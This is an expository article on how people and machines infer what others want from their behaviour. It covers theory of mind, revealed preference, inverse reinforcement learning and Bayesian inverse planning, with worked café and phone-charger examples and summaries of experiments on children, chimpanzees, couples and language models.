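# Modelling human behaviour from beliefs about what others want

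## What it means to predict people from what they want

People commonly predict what someone will do from what she wants and what she believes. Ana wants coffee and believes that the café on the corner is open, so anyone who knows both facts expects her to walk there. If she no longer wants coffee, or thinks the café has shut, the prediction changes. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, or belief-desire psychology. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the underlying ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. Economists and computer scientists have built formal versions that estimate what people want from records of behaviour, such as shopping, driving or choosing between gambles. They use these estimates to forecast what people will do next, or to help them do it.

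The ability appears early in life. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a 2006 experiment by Liszkowski and colleagues in which infants aged 12 to 18 months watched an adult write with a marker. The marker fell off the table without the adult noticing. When the adult began to search, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored the other objects.

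### Three tasks that look like one

When an infant fetches the marker, the natural interpretation is that the infant inferred from the adult's searching that the adult wanted it, and then decided how to respond. These are two separate tasks, and predicting what the adult will do next is a third.

Someone who knows that Ana wants coffee can predict that she will walk to get some. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts behaviour from beliefs and wants a forward model. Someone who sees Ana walking and infers that she wants coffee needs an inverse model, which works from actions to wants. A friend who sees her putting her coat on, guesses that she wants coffee and switches the kettle on to save her the trip is basing his own action on what he infers about hers.

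According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), philosophers who regard folk psychology as a theory have usually assumed that prediction and explanation are symmetrical, in that both require the observer to represent how the other person's mental states fit together. Both do seem to require this, but explanation seems harder. If we know that someone wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that they will walk there. But someone seen walking to the café might want coffee, want to see the barista or want to get out of the rain, and even unlimited observation may leave several of these explanations possible. A person can therefore be good at predicting what coffee-lovers do but poor at identifying who loves coffee.

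Accurate forecasting also does not show that the forecaster understands what anyone wants. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) built a simple program that played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. The program predicted the opponent's moves by counting past ones, without any information about what the opponent wanted, and was right 97.4% of the time.

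The same experiment shows the gap between predicting someone and acting sensibly on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues gave the game to several large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They measured how often a model correctly predicted the opponent's next move, which they call literal theory of mind, and how far its own play fell short of the best possible reply, which they call functional theory of mind. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply scores 1 a round and random play scores 0 on average. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent correctly 96.8% of the time, but its play fell short of the best reply by 0.971 a round, about as far as random play would. If it had played the winning move against each move it predicted, the shortfall would have been 0.048.

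Those models are old now, and the researchers used separate prompts for the prediction and the move, which may have contributed to the gap between them. But *EnactToM* (2026) still reports a gap in seven frontier models, on harder, cooperative tasks.

People who can predict others don't necessarily use the prediction, though Riemer and colleagues think they do, or at least that psychologists who test people assume so. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* points out that adults pass the standard tests with little trouble but still vary a good deal in whether they use what they know about other minds. Its example is Prue Leith, a judge on a British baking contest, who in 2017 congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before the broadcast because she had forgotten that she was in a different time zone. The laboratory evidence is less clear. *Why are there limits on theory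 of mind use?* discusses experiments by Keysar and colleagues in which adults following spoken instructions often failed to allow for what the speaker could not know. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* replies that the scripted instructions were uncooperative, and that the listeners' apparent failures were reasonable readings of them. How often people fail to use what they know about other minds is therefore open to dispute, but it is clear that they sometimes do.

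### Chimpanzees, shoppers and helicopters

Three fields arrived at the problem separately. In psychology, the phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system of inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests and commercial television. She watched short films of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on a problem in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it, perhaps because a chimpanzee is strong enough to move the box without emptying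 it.

Premack and Woodruff ruled out the possibility that Sarah was matching objects in the film to objects in the photograph, because every object appeared in every film. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence, or choosing what she would do in the actor's place, an explanation they call empathy. If she was using empathy, she credited the actor with a purpose but inferred nothing about what he knew. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she understood both that the actor wanted the bananas and that he knew how to get them. They admitted that this experiment could not decide between the explanations, and proposed other experiments that might.

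The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters well beyond chimpanzees. An observer who attributes only motives will misread anyone who acts on a mistake. (A motive is the want that moves a person to a particular act. Ana may like good coffee all year round, but it is her motive only on the mornings when it gets her out of the door.)

Economists, by contrast, hoped to do without mental states altogether. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals that she prefers x to y. Her choices pass Samuelson's test of consistency if she never also reveals that she prefers y to x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to rule out longer cycles, such as preferring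 x to y, y to z and z to x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite record of prices and purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, then the shopper's choices maximise some utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, observes that a programme intended to rid economics of utility thus produced tools for recovering it.

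Beck also sets out the standard objection that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, an observer who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Consumer theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that shoppers know what is on the shelf, which is often close to true in a shop but much less so elsewhere.

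Some economists and philosophers answer that a preference, in economics, is only a pattern in choices, so there is no hidden fact for the observer to get wrong. Beck rejects this, and the wasabi case seems to support him, because what Sam will do after reading the label depends on something her past choice did not show. A preference is better understood as a person's ranking of outcomes by her own standards, and her choices as evidence, sometimes poor, about that ranking.

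The machine-learning version is the youngest. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem he named inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) restates Russell's problem as working out what reward an agent is maximising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense (if they matter) and a model of the environment (if there is one). Andrew Ng and Russell published the first working methods in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In an early success, a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward function estimated from an expert operator's flying.

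Econometricians had by then spent years on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the econometric work to Daniel McFadden in 1973 and Rust himself in 1987. They show that the two fields began separately but now use much the same mathematics.

### States, actions and rewards

That shared mathematics starts from the Markov decision process, a way of writing down a situation in which someone makes choices over time. It has five parts. The states are the situations the person may be in, and the actions are what she can do in each. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function gives each situation and action a value, and stands in, numerically, for her preferences. The discount factor γ, a number between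 0 and 1, says how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The person's aim is to make the discounted total as large as she can on average:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

Suppose a man goes to bed with his phone half charged. He can fetch the charger or leave it. The phone will certainly last the next day if he charges it overnight, but otherwise it has an even chance of dying. Fetching the charger is a small nuisance, with a reward of −1, and a day with a dead phone has a reward of −10. If γ is 0.9 and we look only one day ahead, fetching the charger has a value of −1 and leaving it has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. If he does what is best according to his own preferences, he fetches the charger.

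His policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, he fetches the charger with probability 1 when his phone is half charged. (Economists generally use "policy" for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust note.) Deriving his policy from his reward function required assuming that he always takes the action with the higher value. An assumption that links what a person wants to what he does is a behavioural model, which is close to what Ho and Griffiths mean by a forward model. The one used here, perfect rationality, is the simplest. Ho and Griffiths say it is false of human beings, and psychologists have been documenting exceptions since the 1970s, so most practical work uses a less strict model.

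IRL estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, given a behavioural model. An observer sees the man fetch his charger every night and knows the odds of a dead phone. If she assumes that he is rational, she can conclude that a dead phone is at least 2.2 times as bad for him as fetching the charger, since otherwise he would not bother. Without a behavioural model such as this, she could conclude nothing, because he might be fetching it out of habit or for enjoyment.

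### Why not just copy the behaviour?

An easier way to predict the man with the phone is to record what he does and expect him to keep doing it. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. It doesn't require assuming that he is rational or that he wants anything.

The copied rule fails when the situation changes. Suppose he buys a phone with a better battery, and the chance that it dies after a night off the charger falls from one half to one in twenty. Leaving the charger now has a value of 0.9 × 0.05 × (−10) = −0.45, which is better than the −1 for fetching it, so he stops fetching it. The copied rule still predicts that he will fetch the charger every night, while the reward function, combined with the new odds, predicts the change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Russell with the general point that a slight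 change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward function as useful as before.

Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what Danes would do under a lower one, so a method that only copied their behaviour could not forecast it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results come from a simulation, and their accuracy depends on the estimated preferences and the behavioural model.

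The advantage has limits. If the observer knows only that, for the man with the phone, a dead battery is at least 2.2 times as bad as fetching the charger, she cannot predict what he will do with the new phone. He will stop charging it nightly if the ratio is below about 22 and carry on if it is above. Assumptions about what people want also seem to help mainly when data are scarce or circumstances are new. Ho and Griffiths review studies in which people chose between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, although a model that mixed the classic theories matched the network with far less data.

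### Ana and the two cafés

Ana can buy her coffee at either of two cafés. Walking to the near one takes 1 unit of effort, and walking to the far one takes 3. One morning an observer sees her walk past the turning for the near café and on to the far one.

Suppose a woman walks to a distant café when there is one nearby. She may prefer the distant café's coffee by enough to justify the longer walk, or she may like both cafés equally and think the near one is closed. In a Markov decision process, the first explanation concerns her reward function and the second concerns her beliefs about the transitions, meaning what she expects to find if she walks to the near café. Her walk looks the same either way. But if a sign on her route announced tomorrow that the near café was open, she would go there under the second explanation and still go to the distant one under the first. A friend who wanted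 to help would also have to know which explanation was true. If she prefers the distant café's coffee, he might bring her a cup of it. If she is mistaken about the near café, he need only tell her that it is open.

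## How people infer what others want, and how often they are wrong

An observer who sees Ana walk to the far café cannot be sure whether she went because of her tastes or her beliefs, but he can work out which is more likely. According to inverse planning, an influential account of how people do this, the observer imagines what a roughly rational person would do under each combination of beliefs and desires, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit what Ana did. A roughly rational person usually, but not always, takes the action that would best serve their desires if their beliefs were true.

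Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana strongly prefers the far café's coffee and a 70% chance that she likes both cafés equally. He also thinks there is a 10% chance that she believes the near café is closed, whatever her tastes. If she likes both equally and thinks both are open, going to the near one saves her 2 units of effort, so he expects her to walk to the far one only 10% of the time. In every other case, the far café is the sensible choice, and he expects her to go there 90% of the time.

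| What Ana wants | What she believes about the near café | Probability before the walk | Chance that she would walk to the far café | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both equally | Open | 63% | 10% | 16% |
| Likes both equally | Closed | 7% | 90% | 16% |
| Prefers the far café | Open | 27% | 90% | 61% |
| Prefers the far café | Closed | 3% | 90% | 7% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the walk, then divides each product by the total of all four so that the results add up to 100%. In the top row, 63% × 10% is 6.3%, the four products total 39.6%, and 6.3 divided by 39.6 is 16%.

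After one walk, the chance that Ana prefers the far café has risen from 30% to 68%, and the chance that she thinks the near café is closed from 10% to 23%. The two are now linked, so evidence about what she believes also bears on what she wants. If the observer learns that she had just read a sign saying the near café was open, he can drop both rows in which she thinks it is closed, and the chance that she prefers the far café rises to 79%.

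### The hungry student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Participants watched short animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, who leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to his campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the near spot from his office, while a building hides the far one.

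In one animation, the Korean truck is in the near spot and the Lebanese truck in the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. They could not have reached this answer by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards, because the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

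The researchers wrote a computer model that does what Ana's observer did, in more detail. The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs rationally from what he sees. It also assumes that he plans a route to the food he likes, that each step costs him a little, and that he occasionally makes a poor choice. This is a Markov decision process for someone who cannot see the whole situation, which computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For a single action, the calculation is:

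Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the student's action, D is his desires, P is what he sees, and S is the situation, including where the trucks are. B₀ is his belief before he looks, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B stands for the two together. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The factors on the right are easiest to read from the end:

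- Pr(B₀, D, S) is how likely the observer thought this combination was before the student did anything.
- Pr(P | S) is the chance that the student would see P in that situation.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the chance that seeing P would change his belief from B₀ to B₁.
- Pr(A | B₁, D) is the chance that he would then act as he did.

The model repeats this over the whole walk for every combination on a grid of possible beliefs and desires. Its conclusions about what the student wants therefore depend on its conclusions about what he believed, as in Ana's case.

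In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 animations. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw the student's path and had to infer where the food carts were. The researchers told them that he liked Afghan food best, Burmese second and Colombian third, that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would keep looking until he found the best cart that was open.

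In one of these paths he looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns to the north to eat. The Afghan cart cannot be in the north, because he would have stopped there straight away if it were open and would not have come back if it were closed. If the Colombian cart were in the west, he would have gone on to the east, hoping to find the Afghan one. So the Afghan cart must be in the west, and closed, which leaves the Burmese cart in the north and the Colombian one in the east. Most participants and the model gave this answer.

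Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, walking takes him no effort. The third predicted participants' ratings directly from his movements, such as whether he was heading towards a particular truck, without modelling his mental states. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

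| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the movement model predicted ratings of belief about as well, although only after the researchers fitted ten numbers to the participants' ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model's success with desires came almost entirely from telling seven broad types of walk apart. Among walks of the same type, its predictions about desires had no detectable relationship to what participants said. The researchers also left out five of their 78 animations because the student's behaviour in them did not make sense for a rational agent. We therefore can't tell from the results what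 people conclude when someone seems to behave irrationally, which is often when an observer most needs help.

### Weighing costs against rewards

The model that ignored the cost of walking did badly, and this suggests that people pay attention to what an action costs as well as to where it leads. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people do this from infancy. On their account, we assume that others choose whatever gives them the largest reward after subtracting the cost of getting it:

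U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

U is the utility of taking action A to reach outcome S, R is the reward from the outcome, and C is the cost of the action. If someone crosses the city for a particular loaf of bread, we conclude that she likes it a lot, but we learn much less about how much she likes it if she buys it next door. Infants seem to reason similarly. According to *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024), ten-month-olds infer how much a character values a goal from how steep a hill it will climb to reach it.

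Someone who looks only at which option a person picks will sometimes get that person's preferences wrong. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, tested whether five- and six-year-olds can avoid this mistake. The children watched a puppet, Ernie, choose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on a low box, he took the banana. When the banana was on a tall box, which he found tiring to climb, he took the watermelon from the low box. Twelve of the 16 children said that he preferred the fruit he took when both were equally easy to reach. They could not have worked this out by counting his choices, because he had chosen each fruit once. In a control version, the fruit moved in the same way but stayed on the table, so neither choice involved a climb, and only 7 of 16 children gave that answer.

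Sixteen children is a small sample, but a second experiment with different puppets supports the same conclusion. Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, and Grover liked both equally. When the cookie was on the tall box and the cracker on the low one, both puppets took the cracker. The experimenter said that one of them could not climb the tall box and asked which one. Neither had tried, but 12 of 16 children picked Cookie Monster, presumably because he had a reason to climb and Grover did not. When the researchers swapped the roles and changed the treats, 13 of 16 picked Grover.

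The children could solve these puzzles because the experimenter had told them something about the costs or the preferences. Without such help, people with very different preferences and abilities could explain the same act. If Sally climbs over a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies and find climbing hard, or she may be mildly hungry and good at climbing. Her climb shows only that the cookie was worth more to her than the effort. These possibilities lead to different predictions about whether she would climb a higher wall.

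*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) uses a model of choice from economics to explain related findings on how children learn what other people like. In the model, the child assumes that people pick the option with the greatest subjective utility, much as an econometrician does when estimating shoppers' tastes from their purchases.

### Is theory of mind a kind of inverse reinforcement learning?

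Jara-Ettinger argues in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) that our understanding of other people's minds is roughly equivalent to a reinforcement learning model, in which beliefs about the world and a reward function together produce a policy. Inferring someone's beliefs and desires from their actions is then inverse reinforcement learning, extended to cover beliefs as well as desires.

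Jara-Ettinger gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. You might suppose that she lost track of time or got the date wrong. Then you remember that the coffee shop has another branch next to her office, and realise that she is probably waiting for you there. Each explanation accounts for her absence, so there is reason to keep looking after finding one that works. In his view, people consider several explanations and weigh them by how well they fit, as Ana's observer did.

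The argument is persuasive about what people have to work out, but less so about how they do it. Jara-Ettinger himself lists several ways in which the models of the time fell short of human reasoning, three of which matter here.

The models represented a belief as a complete description of how the world might be. But when Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, we infer that she didn't know about the wine without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people start by assuming that others share most of their beliefs, then look only for the differences that matter.

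The models also represented desires as a number for each state of the world, without modelling what determines that number. For example, one person may like coffee only after eating, while another may like coffee with sugar but not coffee or sugar alone. An observer who knows only the numbers for a familiar situation cannot tell what they will be in a new one.

Jara-Ettinger thinks the greatest difficulty may be that the models assumed everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. People forget things, lose patience and overlook solutions that seem obvious afterwards, and they do so to different degrees. Someone who knows that a friend is forgetful takes this into account when she fails to turn up.

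He adds that theory of mind may work for people because it only approximates how they choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues similarly compare the naive utility calculus to our everyday understanding of physics, which is wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball. They state explicitly that the calculus is a theory of how people think others act, not how others actually act.

### How accurate are people about each other?

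That distinction also limits what we can learn from the food-truck experiments. Their correlations measure how well a model predicts onlookers' judgements about a fictional student, who had no real desires to check those judgements against. If every participant had misread him in the same way, a model that made the same mistake would have scored just as well. Baker and colleagues think people's inferences are probably accurate when someone is simply walking towards food, because humans are likely to be good at planning such walks. But they also suggest that people may continue to assume that others are rational in situations where they are not.

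To find out how often people are right about each other, researchers have to compare people's guesses with the truth, or at least with what the other person reports. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes 25 experiments that did this to test whether perspective taking, which means deliberately imagining that you are the other person, makes people more accurate. The paper also reports a survey in which 336 people read about one of the tests and predicted its result. About 68% expected perspective taking to increase accuracy, and the rest divided almost equally between expecting it to reduce accuracy and expecting no difference.

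In the first fifteen experiments, participants saw strangers in photographs or videos. They named the emotion shown by a face or posture, judged what someone was thinking from a picture of the eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. In most of the next nine, they predicted how a romantic partner, or a stranger they had just met, would rate activities, films, jokes, videos, works of art or statements of opinion. In every experiment, some participants were told to imagine themselves in the other person's position, while a control group was not.

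Perspective taking did not consistently improve accuracy. Across all 25 experiments, people who tried it were slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores differ from person to person). This loss was not very reliable. On the fake-smile test, for example, perspective taking significantly reduced accuracy in one experiment and significantly increased it in the next. The evidence that the instruction to take another person's perspective doesn't help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

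The experiments tested whether deliberately imagining another person's point of view adds anything, and it seems not to. The results don't show that theory of mind is useless, because people in the control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt, and were free to imagine that person's point of view if they wanted to.

The control groups also show roughly how accurate people are when left to themselves. In one experiment, participants predicted how far someone would agree with statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". The average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.33 for romantic partners, but only 0.07 for strangers after a short conversation. Partners did better when predicting how much the other person liked activities such as tennis and washing up, with average correlations of 0.64 and 0.68 in two experiments.

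### Why less bias need not mean more accuracy

Taking another person's perspective did make people less egocentric, meaning that they relied less on what they themselves knew or thought. In four of the experiments, participants read about a girl, Vicki, whose sister moves her violin to another container while Vicki is outside. Participants knew where the violin was, but Vicki did not. Those who tried to take her perspective thought it less likely that she would look in the new container.

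Less egocentric people are not necessarily more accurate about what others think. They must be in the Vicki test, because it is set up so that the participant's own knowledge gives the wrong answer. But in ordinary life our own opinions are often a good guide to other people's, because most of us hold the majority view on most questions, and we tend to marry and befriend people who agree with us.

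Suppose Ruth and Tom agree on 16 out of 20 yes-or-no questions. If Ruth predicts Tom's answers by giving her own, which psychologists call projection, she gets 16 right. Now suppose she tries to see things from his side and changes 6 of her predictions. If she has no idea which questions they disagree on, an average of 4.8 changes will turn a right answer into a wrong one, and only 1.2 will do the reverse, so her average score falls to 12.4. To do better than projection, she must be right about more than half of her changes, which is difficult when they disagree on only 4 questions.

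Something similar seems to happen in real marriages. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, examined the standard assumption that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when they predict other people's. Eyal and colleagues report that the married couples in his study made some allowance for their differences, but would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had projected their own views completely.

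Eyal and colleagues also tested this strategy in several experiments, asking some participants to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. These participants relied much more on their own views than the control group did, but were not significantly less accurate.

Perspective taking should help when two people disagree and the observer knows it. Eyal and colleagues point out that psychologists have often chosen to study these cases, such as buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats on a divisive issue. Anything that makes people less egocentric will make them more accurate here, even if they learn nothing new about the other side. Results from these cases therefore don't show that perspective taking will help in others, such as when a married couple is choosing a film.

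### Asking the other person

In the last of the 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues tested the more obvious strategy of asking the other person. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, and asked one member of each couple to predict how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all 20 statements or only half of them. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

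| What the predictor did first | Answers predicted exactly, out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 0.66 and 0.65 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 |

Guessing at random would get about 3 of the 20 exactly right, so the control group's 4.9 is not impressive after ten years together. Those who asked did much better, but only on the statements they had asked about. (The researchers had chosen statements that were largely unrelated to one another, so an answer to one was little help with the rest.)

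Asking gives people new information about someone, whereas perspective taking makes them rearrange what they already know. The people who asked their partner had more or less been given the answers, but surprisingly, they were no more confident overall than those who had not asked. On average, across all the groups, participants thought they had predicted 13.7 answers exactly, but the true figure was 6.2.

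People can get new information about others without conversation. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) asked people to estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, and let them either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. Participants were substantially more accurate when they looked at the pictures, but they overestimated how much they could learn from the face. The paper suggests this is partly because people underestimate how similarly others react to the same situation, that is, they project too little.

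Both strategies have limits. The person may be unavailable, as when relatives have to choose treatment for someone who is unconscious, or may have a reason to lie. Asking also had an advantage in Eyal and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers themselves found out what the partners thought by asking them. Suppose a man sincerely says he would love to spend a year in Paris, but would turn down the chance. A wife who repeats his answer would score well in the experiment, even though she would be wrong about what he would choose.

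### Why motives are hard to predict

The results for the food trucks and the couples differ partly because an observer has very little to get wrong with the food trucks. The student only wants lunch, there are three kinds of food, and the observer can count every step the student takes to get one. One of the statements put to the couples was about whether they would like a year in London or Paris. Whether someone would like that depends on her job, her savings, her mother's health and how she feels about being a foreigner. An observer may not know half of these things, or how much each one matters to her.

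Even a simple act such as walking to a café can have several motives, and Jara-Ettinger points out that an observer can't tell how many from actions alone. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that people normally assume someone wants the outcome and puts up with the action to get it, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. That assumption is usually sensible, but it would mislead an observer if Ana walks to the far café because she enjoys the walk.

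Habits and social norms also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues apply the naive utility calculus to intentional actions rather than habits, and leave aside more complicated cases involving cultural norms. Such cases are common outside the laboratory. A man who has taken sugar in his tea for thirty years may keep taking it long after he has stopped liking it. A guest who accepts a second helping may be enjoying the food or being polite, so a host who assumes she likes it may keep serving her a dish she doesn't enjoy.

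People also seem to systematically overestimate how much self-interest motivates others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported this in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest* (1998). In *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021), Brick and colleagues repeated two of Miller and Ratner's studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. They compared what people said they would do, or what policies they favoured, with what others expected them to say. According to FORRT's replication record for the 1998 paper, the results agreed with the original. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect people's willingness to give blood, and how far people's views on smoking policy would depend on whether they smoked.

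The result is probably not a fluke, given the size of the samples and the fact that they came from two countries. But the studies measured what people said, not what they did. People who say that money would not affect whether they give blood may be overstating their generosity, in which case observers who expect money to matter are more accurate than the studies suggest. The mistake also differs from egocentrism. People who say they would give blood for nothing, but expect others to do it only for money, would have been more accurate if they had assumed that others were like them.

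People can be wrong about what they will enjoy, as Sam was about the wasabi. This is a mild exception to our assumption so far that the other person has a preference and the observer only has to find it. Even four-year-olds seem to understand that people make this mistake. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". The children could tell that this was the puppet who had never seen the fruits before.

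More seriously, the person may have no settled preference until someone asks her to choose. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average value. One bet in each pair gave a very good chance of a small win, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other gave a smaller chance of a larger win, such as a 33% chance of $16. People chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair from which they had chosen the safer one, so the bet they seemed to prefer depended on how they were asked.

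The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the preference reversal experiments were flawed and set out to discredit them. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported that the reversals remained after they controlled for the explanations an economist would think of first, such as a lack of real incentives.

One interpretation is that people construct a preference when they need one, and that a question about price makes them think more about the size of the prize. Another is that they have a stable preference but are bad at expressing it as a price. Either way, an observer who wants to predict what someone will do needs to know how the choice will be presented, as well as what that person has chosen before.

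Asking has this problem too, since a question may help create the opinion it is meant to uncover. The conversation can also affect the person who asks. In Eyal and colleagues' last experiment, the couples who had discussed all 20 statements held more similar opinions afterwards than the control couples did (average correlations of 0.44 and 0.31). The researchers suspect that some predictors had moved towards their partners' views.

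## Estimating what someone wants from their actions

An observer who can't ask Ana about coffee, or who worries that the question would create the answer, can try to work out what she wants from where she walks. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this a calculation. The methods differ, but most of them involve the same steps:

1. List the options the person had, including those she didn't take.
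2. Describe the rewards she might have, either as a few hypotheses or as a formula with unknown numbers in it.
3. Choose a behavioural model to link those rewards to actions.
4. Compute how likely the observed actions are under each possible reward.
5. Shift belief towards the rewards that make those actions likely.
6. Test the result on behaviour that played no part in the estimate.

Ana can go to the near café, which takes 1 unit of effort, or the far one, which takes 3. Suppose the observer assumes she knows both are open and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either she values the far café's coffee at 6 and the near one's at 2, or she values both at 4.

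For the behavioural model, he again assumes that Ana is roughly rational, but now uses a formula for how often she takes each action. Researchers call someone who follows it noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including the discounted value of whatever follows. The sum runs over all the actions a′ she could take. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action. Computer scientists call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

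For Ana, Q is just the value of the coffee minus the effort of the walk. With β = 1, the results are:

| Hypothesis | Value of going to the far café | Value of going to the near café | Chance that she walks to the far café | Probability after one such walk | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café's coffee | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Likes both equally | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

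If β is 0.5, one walk raises the probability that Ana prefers the far café's coffee to only 0.731, and it takes two walks to reach 0.881. An observer who thinks she is careless should learn less from each of her actions.

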